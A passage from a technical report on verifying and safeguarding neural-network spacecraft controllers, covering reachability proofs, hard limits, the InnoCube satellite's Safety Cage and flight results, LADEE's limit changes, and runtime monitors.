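Designers can use memory that corrects single flipped bits. They can also store a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, and have the computer recalculate it regularly. If the new value differs from the stored one, the computer reloads the weights from a protected copy. However, a corrupted network stays in use until the next check, and a checksum on stored weights does not detect errors that occur during a calculation.

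Engineers can also flip bits deliberately in simulation to see what happens. But running 30,000 simulations for each possible single flip in a network of this size would take about 5 billion runs, so they can test only a sample.

### How network verification works

Network verification replaces individual test points with whole sets of inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the spacecraft or other vehicle by a rule that gives its state one time step later:

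next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε) × δ

Here x is the present state, F(x) is the natural motion and u(x) is the network's command. B converts the command into its effect on the motion, ε is a disturbance from a stated set E, and δ is the length of the step. A verification tool then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a set of starting states, such as every position and speed within certain limits.
2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could issue from those states.
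3. Use the rule above to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether that set overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new set until the end of the period.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the tool has proved safety for every state in the starting set, including those between test points. If one does, the result may be inconclusive. Exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so tools use simpler, slightly larger ones, and the overlap may lie in the extra part.

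A toy network shows how this happens. Its input e is a craft's distance from its approach line, from −1 to 1 metre, and its output is the size of a correcting thrust, in newtons:

thrust = 0.2 × max(0, e) + 0.1 × max(0, −e)

The thrust must stay below 0.25 newtons. Each of the two max terms can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but they can never both be positive. A tool that treats them separately calculates a maximum thrust of 0.3 newtons, so it cannot prove the requirement. If the tool splits the inputs at zero, it gets a maximum of 0.1 newtons for negative e and 0.2 newtons for positive e, and the proof succeeds.

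Splitting can require a lot of computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep growth in computation for the hardest cases. A closed-loop proof, which follows the network and the vehicle together over time, is harder still, because any excess in one set carries into the next step and the sets can grow too large to be useful.

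### The European Space Agency's guidance networks

ESA researchers study networks that calculate the best thrust direction from a spacecraft's current position and speed. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example requirement for an asteroid landing. The network must bring the craft to an altitude of 1 kilometre, within 5 metres, at no more than 15 metres per second. When the craft's mass is uncertain by 5 per cent, the network must meet the speed limit in at least 95 per cent of cases.

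Each trajectory reaches that altitude at a different time, so engineers can't just examine the state at one fixed moment. Origer and colleagues start from one planned trajectory and calculate a Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers that approximates how the later state changes if the starting state changes slightly. They solve the polynomial for the time at which the craft crosses the chosen altitude, then substitute that time back in. This gives a formula for the state at the crossing based on the error at the start, which they can use to calculate the spread of outcomes without simulating each case.

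They applied the method to a 4.6-year flight from the asteroid belt, a landing on the asteroid Psyche and a drone race. An earlier version, proposed in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018), examined trajectories at set times. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) extends the newer version to a landing on comet 67P, with a check 250 metres above the surface. In both landings, a second neural network represents the boundary at that height around the irregular body, so an error in that network would put the check at the wrong height.

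A Taylor polynomial is accurate only near the trajectory on which it is centred. Origer and colleagues estimate how far from that trajectory they can trust it, but concede that the estimate is approximate when the polynomial has a limited number of terms. The method therefore calculates the spread of outcomes around a planned flight, which is weaker than a proof for the whole operating envelope.

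ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a project that aims for firmer guarantees over larger regions, and Evans and Armellin develop the same approach. They split the starting states into patches and calculate a separate polynomial for each. For a polynomial of order n on a patch of size r, the error is at most:

C × r^(n+1)

C is a constant that depends on how sharply the outcome varies. Halving the patch size cuts the error limit of a fifth-order polynomial by a factor of 64. The software keeps splitting patches until the polynomials are accurate enough, then calculates limits on the outcome in each patch and adds an allowance for the remaining error. The green patches on ESA's map are those where every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances, and engineers could use such a map to set the operating envelope.

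Evans and Armellin apply the method to a simplified rendezvous and to a transfer from Earth to Mars. The method requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU because of its sharp corner, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the allowance for error. It also assumes the equations of motion are correct.

### Closed-loop proofs in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition gives a good indication of how large a network current tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmark problems, in which a network controls a simple model of a vehicle or machine. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, although tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 problems, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, improving mainly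 in speed.

One problem is a spacecraft docking in two dimensions, under the control of a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The craft starts between 70 and 106 metres from its target along each axis, at up to 0.28 metres per second along each. For 40 seconds it must obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

No tool proved that the craft stays within the speed limit from every permitted starting state, although simulations suggested that it does. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit's nonlinear shape. The starting states also leave little room for error. At the closest starting position, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396. If a tool overestimates the speed there by even one centimetre per second, the result exceeds the limit and the proof fails. One tool, JuliaReach,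 completed a proof after the researchers halved the range of starting speeds along each axis, which left a quarter of the original starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues introduced a newer tool, CLIPPER, in September 2026. They tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, using versions in which time moves in steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and calculated the sets of reachable states for the four problems whose requirements fail. It took 3.5 seconds to complete the proof for a network that controls the attitude of a rigid body. CLIPPER also failed on the docking problem, as did the five other tools in the comparison.

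Researchers have proved other properties of docking networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof, developed with Stanford researchers, that a craft controlled by a network would always reach its target from anywhere in a bounded region and would never hit it too fast. The proof covers speed only on arrival, whereas the competition's speed limit applies throughout the approach. The programme's researchers say their method works only for small networks with few inputs and outputs, and for fairly simple motion.

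Another approach relies mainly on a conventional controller and uses a neural network to add a correction. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses a docking controller of this kind and puts an upper bound on how strongly a thrust disturbance can affect the motion. This bound is useful to a designer, but it does not by itself rule out a collision.

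Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* adds a term based on the calculated reachable sets to the training objective. In the 2026 competition, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network that steered a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds for a network trained on sets of states instead of single points.

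Cameras make the problem much larger, because each pixel is an input. Akinwande and colleagues studied a car's emergency braking system, with a second network generating the camera images from the distance to an obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved 1,116 of these, including 1,105 that needed only a simple calculation that ignores the network and assumes the weakest braking it could command. Even for the proven cells, the results cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include glare or a dirty lens.

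Every such proof also depends on how the vehicle is modelled. In the competition, three tools proved that a network would keep a pendulum within its permitted angles when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modelled the command as changing continuously, and the same network then violated the requirement. If engineers made a similar timing mistake when modelling a spacecraft, a correct proof might not apply to the real vehicle.

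### Updates and onboard learning

A retrained network poses the same problem as the untested Deep Space 1 patch, but it is harder to solve because retraining usually changes most of the weights at once, so nobody can isolate the change and review it. The earlier clean runs and the proof strictly apply only to the old weights.

Some of the old evidence still applies to the new network. Flight data used to confirm the simulator are still valid as long as the spacecraft hasn't changed. Measurements of how much memory the old network needed and how long it took to calculate a command also remain valid if the new network has the same layout. Engineers can also rerun all the simulations on the new network, which takes little work compared with building the simulator.

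An old proof can carry over if engineers planned for it. The rule used by Akinwande and colleagues allows for any disturbance ε in the set E. Replacing the old network with a new one changes the motion by:

B × (new command − old command)

If this difference lies within E for every state that the proof covers, the new network's effect is no worse than a disturbance the proof already allows for, so the proof still holds. Suppose a proof allows for an unexpected acceleration of 0.002 metres per second squared. If the new network's commands never change the acceleration by more than 0.001, the proof still holds and leaves 0.001 for real disturbances. Most of the benchmark proofs have no such margin, because they assume no disturbance. Engineers would also need to verify the difference over the whole set of states, since checking only a sample would again leave gaps between test points.

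Onboard learning makes all this much harder. A controller that updates its weights once an hour goes through 8,760 versions in a year. At 30,000 runs each, testing them all would take more than 260 million runs. The updates would also often happen while the spacecraft was out of contact with the ground. The checksum becomes less useful too, because the correct weights keep changing. Engineers could limit how far learning may move the commands, as in the calculation above, or rely on bounds that assume nothing about the network.

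Freezing the weights avoids these problems because the network that flies is the one engineers tested, but a frozen network cannot learn to handle a change in the spacecraft. El Hariry and colleagues worked around this by training ten controllers in advance, one for normal operation and nine for different combinations of a failed wheel and an axis to be aligned. A spacecraft can then adapt by switching between frozen networks, but each network needs its own evidence that it works, as does the software that identifies the failed wheel.

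Operators can hand control to a newly uploaded network in stages. At first, the spacecraft might record the network's commands without carrying them out, while the old controller stays in charge. This reveals erratic commands safely, but it doesn't show how the network would respond to the results of its own commands. Operators can then give it control for short periods, far from any obstacle, and extend its authority as its flight record grows.

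Staged release limits the harm from an early mistake and provides evidence from the real spacecraft instead of a simulator. The evidence builds up slowly, since 100 manoeuvres without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Staging does little for one-off events such as a Mars landing, because the first real attempt carries the full risk.

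## Hard limits on what a learned controller may command

Staged release requires confining a network whose behaviour is still uncertain. The simplest way to do this is with hard limits, fixed caps on commands or resources that apply whatever the network outputs. These limits do not depend on the network's weights, so they stay valid when operators upload a retrained network or radiation corrupts the existing one.

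In *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues propose a similar approach for drones. Designers decide beforehand what the software may do and how long it may take, and the aircraft enforces these limits in flight.

A limit applied only in training is weaker than one enforced in flight. Lu and colleagues describe a method called a constrained Markov decision process, which trains a policy to keep its average cost within a budget. A policy with a budget of 1 kilogram of fuel could use none on half its flights and 2 kilograms on the other half and still meet it. A hard limit would shut the valve on any flight that reached 1 kilogram.

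### Clipping and forbidden actions

Clipping replaces any command beyond a limit L with the limit itself:

applied command = max(−L, min(L, requested command))

If L is 100 and the network requests 300, the hardware receives 100. A request for 60 passes unchanged.

Clipping can change the direction of a command as well as its size. Suppose a network outputs a command for 300 units of torque about one axis and 100 about another. If the software clips each axis at 100, the two torques become equal, and the spacecraft turns about a different axis from the one commanded. Designers can avoid this by scaling all the torques down by the same factor.

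Clipping also does not limit the cumulative effect of commands. A small torque applied for long enough can still spin a spacecraft dangerously fast, so engineers usually need a second cap on the quantity that accumulates, such as reaction wheel speed.

When a network chooses from a list of options, engineers can use an action mask to remove the forbidden ones. The network gives each option a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

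probability of an option = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all options

An action mask sets the score of a forbidden option to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose a scheduler gives scores of 3 to taking a picture, 1 to transmitting data and 0 to charging the battery. Without the mask, it takes a picture 84 per cent of the time. If the battery is low and the mask forbids pictures, it transmits 73 per cent of the time and charges 27 per cent of the time.

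Lu and colleagues point out that a mask enforces only the restrictions that engineers have encoded. In this example, no rule forbids transmitting on a low battery, so the scheduler will usually do that. A mask also can't directly handle a continuous command such as a torque, and it may forbid every option. If one rule forbids everything except charging and another forbids turning the solar panels towards the Sun while a telescope is open, the scheduler has no permitted action while the telescope is open. Engineers have to decide in advance what happens in that case.

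A limit is especially useful when it matches a range that engineers have already analysed. NASA's Space Launch System rocket has an adaptive controller, which isn't a neural network but changes its own behaviour in flight. It multiplies the conventional controller's steering command by a gain, which it raises when the rocket responds sluggishly and lowers when the rocket starts to vibrate. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that keeps this gain between 0.5 and 2.

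Those numbers come from a standard design guideline that a control loop should stay stable if its gain halves or doubles. The caps therefore keep the adaptive part within a range that engineers can check with familiar methods. They still needed further analysis, because a changing gain can destabilise a loop that would be stable at any fixed value. On the Artemis I launch in November 2022, the gain mostly stayed within 10 per cent of 1, so the flight provided little evidence about behaviour at the caps.

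### Budgets for fuel, energy and time

A budget limits a total, such as the energy drained from a battery. In the earlier example of a heater draining a Mars orbiter's battery at 10 watts, operators needed about 33 hours to respond. An onboard rule that switches off the heater once the battery has lost 100 watt-hours would act after ten hours, leaving 500 of the 600 watt-hours the spacecraft could safely lose.

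Fuel budgets need more care because a spacecraft may need fuel to stop. The inspection craft described earlier is five metres from a space station, and its thrusters can accelerate it by 0.01 metres per second squared. A budget of 20 seconds of thrust limits its speed to 0.2 metres per second. But if the network uses the whole budget to thrust towards the station, the craft will coast the remaining three metres and hit the station 15 seconds later. The braking program therefore needs a fuel reserve that the network cannot use, and it must take over within five seconds of the burn ending.

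A time limit ends the network's control after a fixed period, however well the network is performing. This limits slow harms, such as a gradual loss of battery charge, but may not help against fast ones. The InnoCube experiment combined a time limit with clipping, wheel-speed caps and an automatic shutdown.

### Training the InnoCube controller

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turns the satellite to a chosen orientation by directly commanding its three reaction wheels. An earlier European project had planned to let a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on the OPS-SAT satellite, but full AI control never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

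Once a second, the network received 39 numbers, including the satellite's pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds at the current and previous steps, along with the last wheel command carried out. It had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and output a torque for each wheel.

The team trained the network entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. It earned the most reward for being within about 1 degree of the target and turning slowly, and lost reward for moving away. The simulator varied the orbit and changed the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent. It also added sensor noise, which the team based on measurements from a vacuum chamber and increased by 20 per cent as a precaution.

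The original design had a second network to control magnetic coils, which push against the Earth's magnetic field. This network was meant to keep the wheels near 500 revolutions per minute (rpm), because InnoCube measures and controls wheel speed poorly below about 350 rpm. These manoeuvres took more than 33 minutes, but at first the team could test only while the satellite was in contact with the ground, for 12 minutes at most, so they flew the wheel network alone.

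### The Safety Cage

Before the flights, the team did a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rank the consequences. The main danger was that a faulty controller could use the wheels to spin the satellite at more than 20 degrees per second. This could strain the flexible antenna rods, disrupt communications and make it harder to keep the solar panels pointed at the Sun.

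Two slower failures could have the same result. Turning off the wheels without first removing their built-up momentum transfers that momentum to the satellite. Sustained wrong commands to the magnetic coils can also spin up the satellite.

The team addressed these risks with a Safety Cage, a design recommended in a European handbook on machine learning in space. It consists of a set of limits that operators can change by command from the ground and a monitoring module that runs alongside the controller and checks sensor and wheel data against those limits.

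| Quantity | Limit in the first test | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, X and Y axes | 1,000 rpm | 1,500 rpm |
| Wheel speed, Z axis | 500 rpm | 700 rpm |
| Change in wheel speed each second | 50 rpm | 100 rpm |
| Satellite's rotation about any axis | 20 degrees per second | 20 degrees per second |

The software enforced the wheel limits by clipping. If the satellite exceeded the rotation limit, the Safety Cage would immediately disable the network and put the attitude control system into an idle state, in which it sends no commands to the wheels or coils. After a set period, it would switch off the wheels to save power. Operators would then have to reset the system before another experiment.

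An idle satellite can keep tumbling, which would be dangerous for many spacecraft. InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and generates more power than it uses even while tumbling, so doing nothing is a safe response for this satellite.

Once the team could run experiments out of contact with the ground, they limited each one to 15 minutes for reasons of safety and power. The limit also restricts the build-up of momentum. InnoCube turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, and after partial compensation by the coils it kept a magnetic moment of about 0.11 ampere square metres. In a field of 40 microtesla, which is typical of low orbit, the worst case over 15 minutes (900 seconds) is:

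0.11 × 0.00004 × 900 ≈ 0.004 newton metre seconds

This is about as much momentum as the Z wheel can hold at 700 rpm. This estimate assumes the field pushes in the same direction throughout, so the real build-up would usually be smaller. However, a much longer experiment could have used up the wheel's allowance.

### What the wheel caps guarantee

Djebko and colleagues say that the wheel limits put a bound on how fast the satellite can turn. Their data make it possible to calculate that bound. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, any momentum a wheel gains in one direction must appear in the satellite's body in the other:

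body rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed ÷ body inertia

Each wheel has an inertia of 0.0000568 kilogram square metres. At the later X-axis cap of 1,500 rpm, which is 9,000 degrees per second, the body rate is:

0.0000568 × 9,000 ÷ 0.0428 ≈ 12 degrees per second

The same calculation for each axis gives:

| Axis | Body inertia (kg m²) | Highest rate under the first caps | Highest rate under the later caps |
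|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 8 degrees per second | 12 degrees per second |
| Y | 0.0422 | 8 degrees per second | 12 degrees per second |
| Z | 0.00985 | 17 degrees per second | 24 degrees per second |

InnoCube is long and thin, so it spins much more easily about its long axis, Z, than about the others. The Z wheel therefore has the lowest cap but can still produce the fastest spin. From rest, any Z cap above about 578 rpm lets the network exceed the rotation limit of 20 degrees per second. The first cap, 500 rpm, prevented this without the monitor. When the team raised it to 700 rpm, the wheel caps alone could no longer keep the satellite within the limit, so it depended on the automatic shutdown.

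The caps still greatly reduced how fast the wheels could spin the satellite. Each wheel is specified to store up to 0.03 newton metre seconds of angular momentum, enough to spin the satellite at about 40 degrees per second around X and 175 around Z. If the satellite started from rest, the later caps would limit the Z rate to about 24 degrees per second, even if the monitor failed.

Clipping the torque also gave the monitor more time. At 100 rpm per second, the Z wheel can change the satellite's rotation by at most 3.5 degrees per second each second. The network's original training allowed 336 rpm per second, enough to change it by almost 12. The attitude control system runs once a second, so without the tighter clip the satellite could go well past the limit between checks.

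All these bounds change if the satellite is already turning. When one manoeuvre began on 13 December 2025, InnoCube was rotating at about 6 degrees per second around Z. Adding the 24 degrees per second that the wheel could contribute gives a worst case of about 30. Even the original 500 rpm cap would have allowed more than 23 degrees per second from that starting rate. To rely on the wheel caps alone, operators would need to set them even lower or wait until the satellite was nearly still before starting a trial.

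### Results in orbit

The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in contact with the ground. The network settled the satellite within 1 degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of data.

The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not reproduce. After power-on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three did not start together. Their measured speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 rpm when the satellite's motion had not changed. On 8 December, the X wheel twice did not respond to the network's commands for several seconds and then suddenly sped up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The network's training had not included these faults, but it still reached its target once the wheels responded.

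The safety caps may have made the wheel faults matter more. With a cap of 700 rpm, half of the Z wheel's permitted range lay in the band where InnoCube measures wheel speed poorly. A false jump in measured speed could also make a wheel appear to exceed its cap. On 15 December the Z wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm, and the same jump in a wheel turning at 520 rpm would give a reading of about 705 rpm.

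On 17 December the network performed seven manoeuvres in one 15-minute session. The first began from whatever orientation the satellite had, and the other six were the same 120-degree turn. All seven succeeded, meaning that the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds. They took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation.

InnoCube's default controller, which uses a proportional-derivative law, had succeeded in three of seven turns in an equivalent set two days earlier. In a separate set of six different turns, the network succeeded in all six and the default controller in two.

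This is weak evidence that learned control is better. The default controller's designers tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees, and they did not aim for high performance. It would have passed all seven manoeuvres if the threshold had been 1.8 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present its results as a reference for the satellite's normal behaviour rather than a direct comparison. They measured the errors by adding up gyroscope readings, with no star tracker to check them, so any gyroscope drift would have affected both controllers' results.

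Seven successes also say little about how often the network would fail. Applying the earlier formula for clean runs gives:

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

If the runs were independent, the network's failure rate could still be as high as about 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Including the six other turns lowers this limit to about 21 per cent. But the runs in each set were probably not independent, because they shared a single session, with the same wheel start-up and similar temperatures. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) says the first tests showed that AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical missions. These flights cannot rule out a failure rate of one in five, which would be unacceptable in such a mission.

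The Safety Cage never intervened in the experiments. The network apparently stayed within its limits, so the flights did not show whether the shutdown would work when needed. The team could test it directly by temporarily lowering the rotation limit to, say, 3 degrees per second and ordering a turn that exceeds it. InnoCube would be a good place for this test because its idle state is harmless.

### Limits that were absent from training

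To a network, a new limit is a change in how the spacecraft responds. InnoCube's first network had trained with wheels that could change speed by 336 rpm each second, but on its first flight the limit was 50. Suppose the satellite is turning around X at 8 degrees per second. The angle it covers while braking is:

stopping angle = rate² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The original wheels could slow the satellite's rotation by about 2.7 degrees per second each second, so it would stop within 12 degrees. Under the limit, the rotation slows by only 0.4 degrees per second each second, and the satellite turns 80 degrees before it stops. A network that had learned to start braking 12 degrees before its target would badly overshoot.

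The first network still reached its target, perhaps partly because its inputs included the last command the wheels had carried out and two successive states of the satellite. But it had also trained with no limit on rotation, so on a long turn it might have exceeded 20 degrees per second and triggered the shutdown. The manoeuvre would then have failed even though the Safety Cage had worked correctly.

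The team therefore retrained the network for a billion more simulated steps with the Safety Cage limits included. They penalised rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, half the shutdown limit, and also penalised sudden changes of command, so that the network could not earn reward by switching rapidly between extremes. All the December manoeuvres used the retrained network. The team kept the hard limits in place because penalties do not guarantee that a network will avoid the penalised behaviour.

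A limit can also cause problems when a controller reaches it. The designers of the Space Launch System's adaptive controller found that its gain could oscillate when adaptation pushed it to its upper or lower cap. VanZwieten and colleagues changed a filter to reduce the oscillation. Tests in which a controller never reaches its limits would not reveal such a problem.

### When a limit blocks a needed action

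Tight limits can stop a spacecraft from doing something it needs to do. This happened to NASA's LADEE, a lunar orbiter with conventional software, within hours of its launch in September 2013. It was spinning too fast after separating from its rocket, so it turned on its reaction wheels to steady itself. The onboard computer promptly shut them down, apparently because they were drawing too much current, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA lunar probe hits snafu, but still on track to moon*.

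SpaceRef's *NASA LADEE Status Report 7 September 2013* (2013) traces the shutdown of LADEE's reaction wheels to limits that engineers had set before launch to protect them. Operators had time to disable the limits responsible and restart the wheels, and did so, because the spacecraft was on course and in no immediate danger. During a landing, the same shutdown could have destroyed the spacecraft.

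A month later, LADEE had to fire its main engine for about four minutes to enter orbit around the Moon. If the burn had started five minutes late, the mission would have lost some of its science, and a delay of more than 20 minutes would have kept it from meeting its science objectives. The normal protection software could have caused such a delay by turning the spacecraft away from the direction it needed to face for the burn.

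*LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, describes how the team turned off most of the automatic responses for the maneuver. Normally, the control system would abort a burn if the pointing error exceeded 10 degrees. The team raised this limit to 180 degrees, the largest possible error, which effectively removed it. They also disabled the automatic closing of the valves that feed the small steering thrusters, although a leaking thruster could have spun up the spacecraft quickly.

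These changes made sense because stopping the burn by mistake was more dangerous than most of the faults the limits guarded against. The team compensated with extra staff and rehearsed responses. To avoid acting on one bad sensor, they required at least four of five separate signs that the engine had stopped before trying to restart it. The burn went ahead without incident.

LADEE's operators could take over because the signal delay to the Moon is short. If the limits were removed from a learned controller entering orbit around Mars, no one could correct it in time. Designers would have to set separate limits for each mission phase in advance, and those for the orbit-insertion burn would have to be loose enough to permit every correction the spacecraft might need. They would also have to protect the switch between sets of limits, because an error there could apply the cruise limits during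 the burn.

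## Runtime monitors and how they fail

Many dangerous situations involve no excessive command, so hard limits alone cannot prevent them. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks behaviour in flight against stated conditions. When a condition fails, the monitor trips, or raises an alarm. Other software then determines whether to replace the learned controller's commands or cut the controller off. InnoCube's Safety Cage included a simple runtime monitor.

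Monitors avoid the hardest part of verification, which is proving that the controller behaves correctly in every situation it might meet. A monitor checks only the current situation. Cardoso and colleagues count this as a strength, because it lets monitors handle large systems and changing surroundings. It is also their main weakness, because a monitor can detect a problem only when signs of it appear in flight.

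### Thresholds and rules over time

The simplest monitor compares one number with a fixed threshold, such as InnoCube's rotation limit of 20 degrees per second. Such a check is easy to test, but it misses any problem that stays below the threshold. It also reacts to a single bad reading, such as one of the false jumps in InnoCube's measured wheel speeds.

Temporal logic, a notation for stating when conditions must hold, lets engineers write rules about patterns over time. The rule below adapts one from He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*:

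trip if H[0,2] (pointing error > 10 degrees)

H means "has held throughout", and [0,2] is the period from two seconds ago until now. With one check a second, the monitor trips only if the error exceeds 10 degrees at three checks in a row. Here are both kinds of check on a short trace:

| Second | Pointing error | Plain threshold of 10 degrees | Rule over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 degrees | – | – |
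| 2 | 12 degrees | trips | – |
| 3 | 6 degrees | – | – |
| 4 | 11 degrees | trips | – |
| 5 | 13 degrees | trips | – |
| 6 | 12 degrees | trips | trips |
| 7 | 9 degrees | – | – |

The rule does not trip on the brief error at second 2, but it trips on the longer one two seconds after that error begins. If the error alternated between 12 and 9 degrees from one check to the next, the rule would never trip. For such cases, He and colleagues suggest another rule that allows at most three brief errors in any 20 seconds.

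Aurandt, Jones and Rozier's *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I* describes 22 such rules for the power system of a small student satellite. One allows only the power system and main computer to be on for the first half hour after the satellite leaves the International Space Station. Another requires a particular power supply to be on whenever the radio is on. The software checks the rules every five seconds. In mock launches on the ground, the team introduced eight kinds of fault, and the satellite recovered from all of them. The monitor also exposed an apparent error in the power system's firmware, which the manufacturer then investigated.

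Rules of this kind catch only the patterns that engineers thought to write down. They also have to match the spacecraft closely. Aurandt (2025) warns in *R2U2 Playground* that the monitoring software used on CySat-I depends heavily on being configured and integrated correctly.

### Unfamiliar inputs

For camera images and similar inputs, engineers can build a monitor that compares each new input with the training data to check for distribution shift, because nobody can write a rule that lists which combinations of a million pixels are safe.

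In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken by a landing aircraft. One monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angles lie within the operating envelope. Another measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the picture is) and quantity of edges, and rejects any picture with an extreme value. If each test excludes the most extreme 1 per cent of the training pictures, the four together could reject up to 4 per cent of ordinary pictures.

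The position check cannot detect fog or a blurred lens, because neither changes where the aircraft is. The picture check can detect them but does not show whether the network will make a mistake. As Dario and colleagues point out, a network may handle an unfamiliar picture correctly and fail on a familiar one.

Testing each measurement separately also misses odd combinations. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements usually vary together. For two measurements it is:

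d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a solar panel's current and a Sun sensor's reading have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is two above and the other two below, d is about 8.9, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

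*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) applies this distance to typed commands for a spacecraft, after a model has turned each command into a list of numbers. The researchers tested it with two kinds of unsupported command, one of which was to collide with the target, and concluded that even this simple method could flag commands far from the familiar ones. It would be less useful for catching a dangerous command that closely resembled a permitted one.

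### A network's own uncertainty

Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers with low scores. However, wrong answers often get very high scores. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an answer may be wrong, but this misses any mistake that the networks share.

A third approach examines the values inside the network while it runs. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tried this in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), with data from a small satellite in low orbit. A neural network chose where the satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The researchers used simulations to fit a statistical model, BetterNet, that predicts from the network's internal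 values whether the network will meet both requirements.

On the flight data, BetterNet's prediction began to worsen about 900 seconds into the test. The satellite broke the 30-degree requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so an operator would have had almost six minutes' warning. However, the network controlling the satellite was working as intended when it turned the satellite away, because the Sun was approaching the target direction. The result shows that internal values can predict a loss of performance, but one episode cannot show how often BetterNet would miss a real error or raise a false alarm.

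### A runway tracker at NASA Ames

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center combined several of these checks in a monitor for a neural network that helps steer an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. They worked in a flight simulator and not on a spacecraft, but their study shows in unusual detail where a monitor's thresholds can come from. The network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

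The team first looked for the conditions under which the network failed. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so they could not try every condition. They used their statistical tool, SYSAI, to choose each new run based on earlier results, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

The results of He and colleagues depended heavily on how far the aircraft was allowed to stray from the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. At the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The network had trained on pictures taken at 9 am. Earlier pictures were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway.

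*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) turns such findings into 28 rules. For example, the network may operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm, its outputs must not freeze or jump about, and an aircraft near the edge of the runway must not head outwards for long. The monitor tolerates short, infrequent violations because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

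One rule deals with dirt on the camera lens, which was harmless in much of the picture but risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Of the two available networks, one performed better overall and the other coped better with dirt. The monitor can therefore switch to the second network when dirt appears in a risky place, instead of shutting down whenever there is any dirt.

These thresholds are still estimates. Performance was good only until about 1 pm in the earlier analysis and dropped after 2 pm in the later one, yet the rule allows operation until 2.30 pm. The edge-of-runway rule has a more serious weakness, because it uses the network's own position estimate. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, the rule does not trigger. The later design adds a separate navigation source, such as GPS, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified.

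### Monitors flown in space

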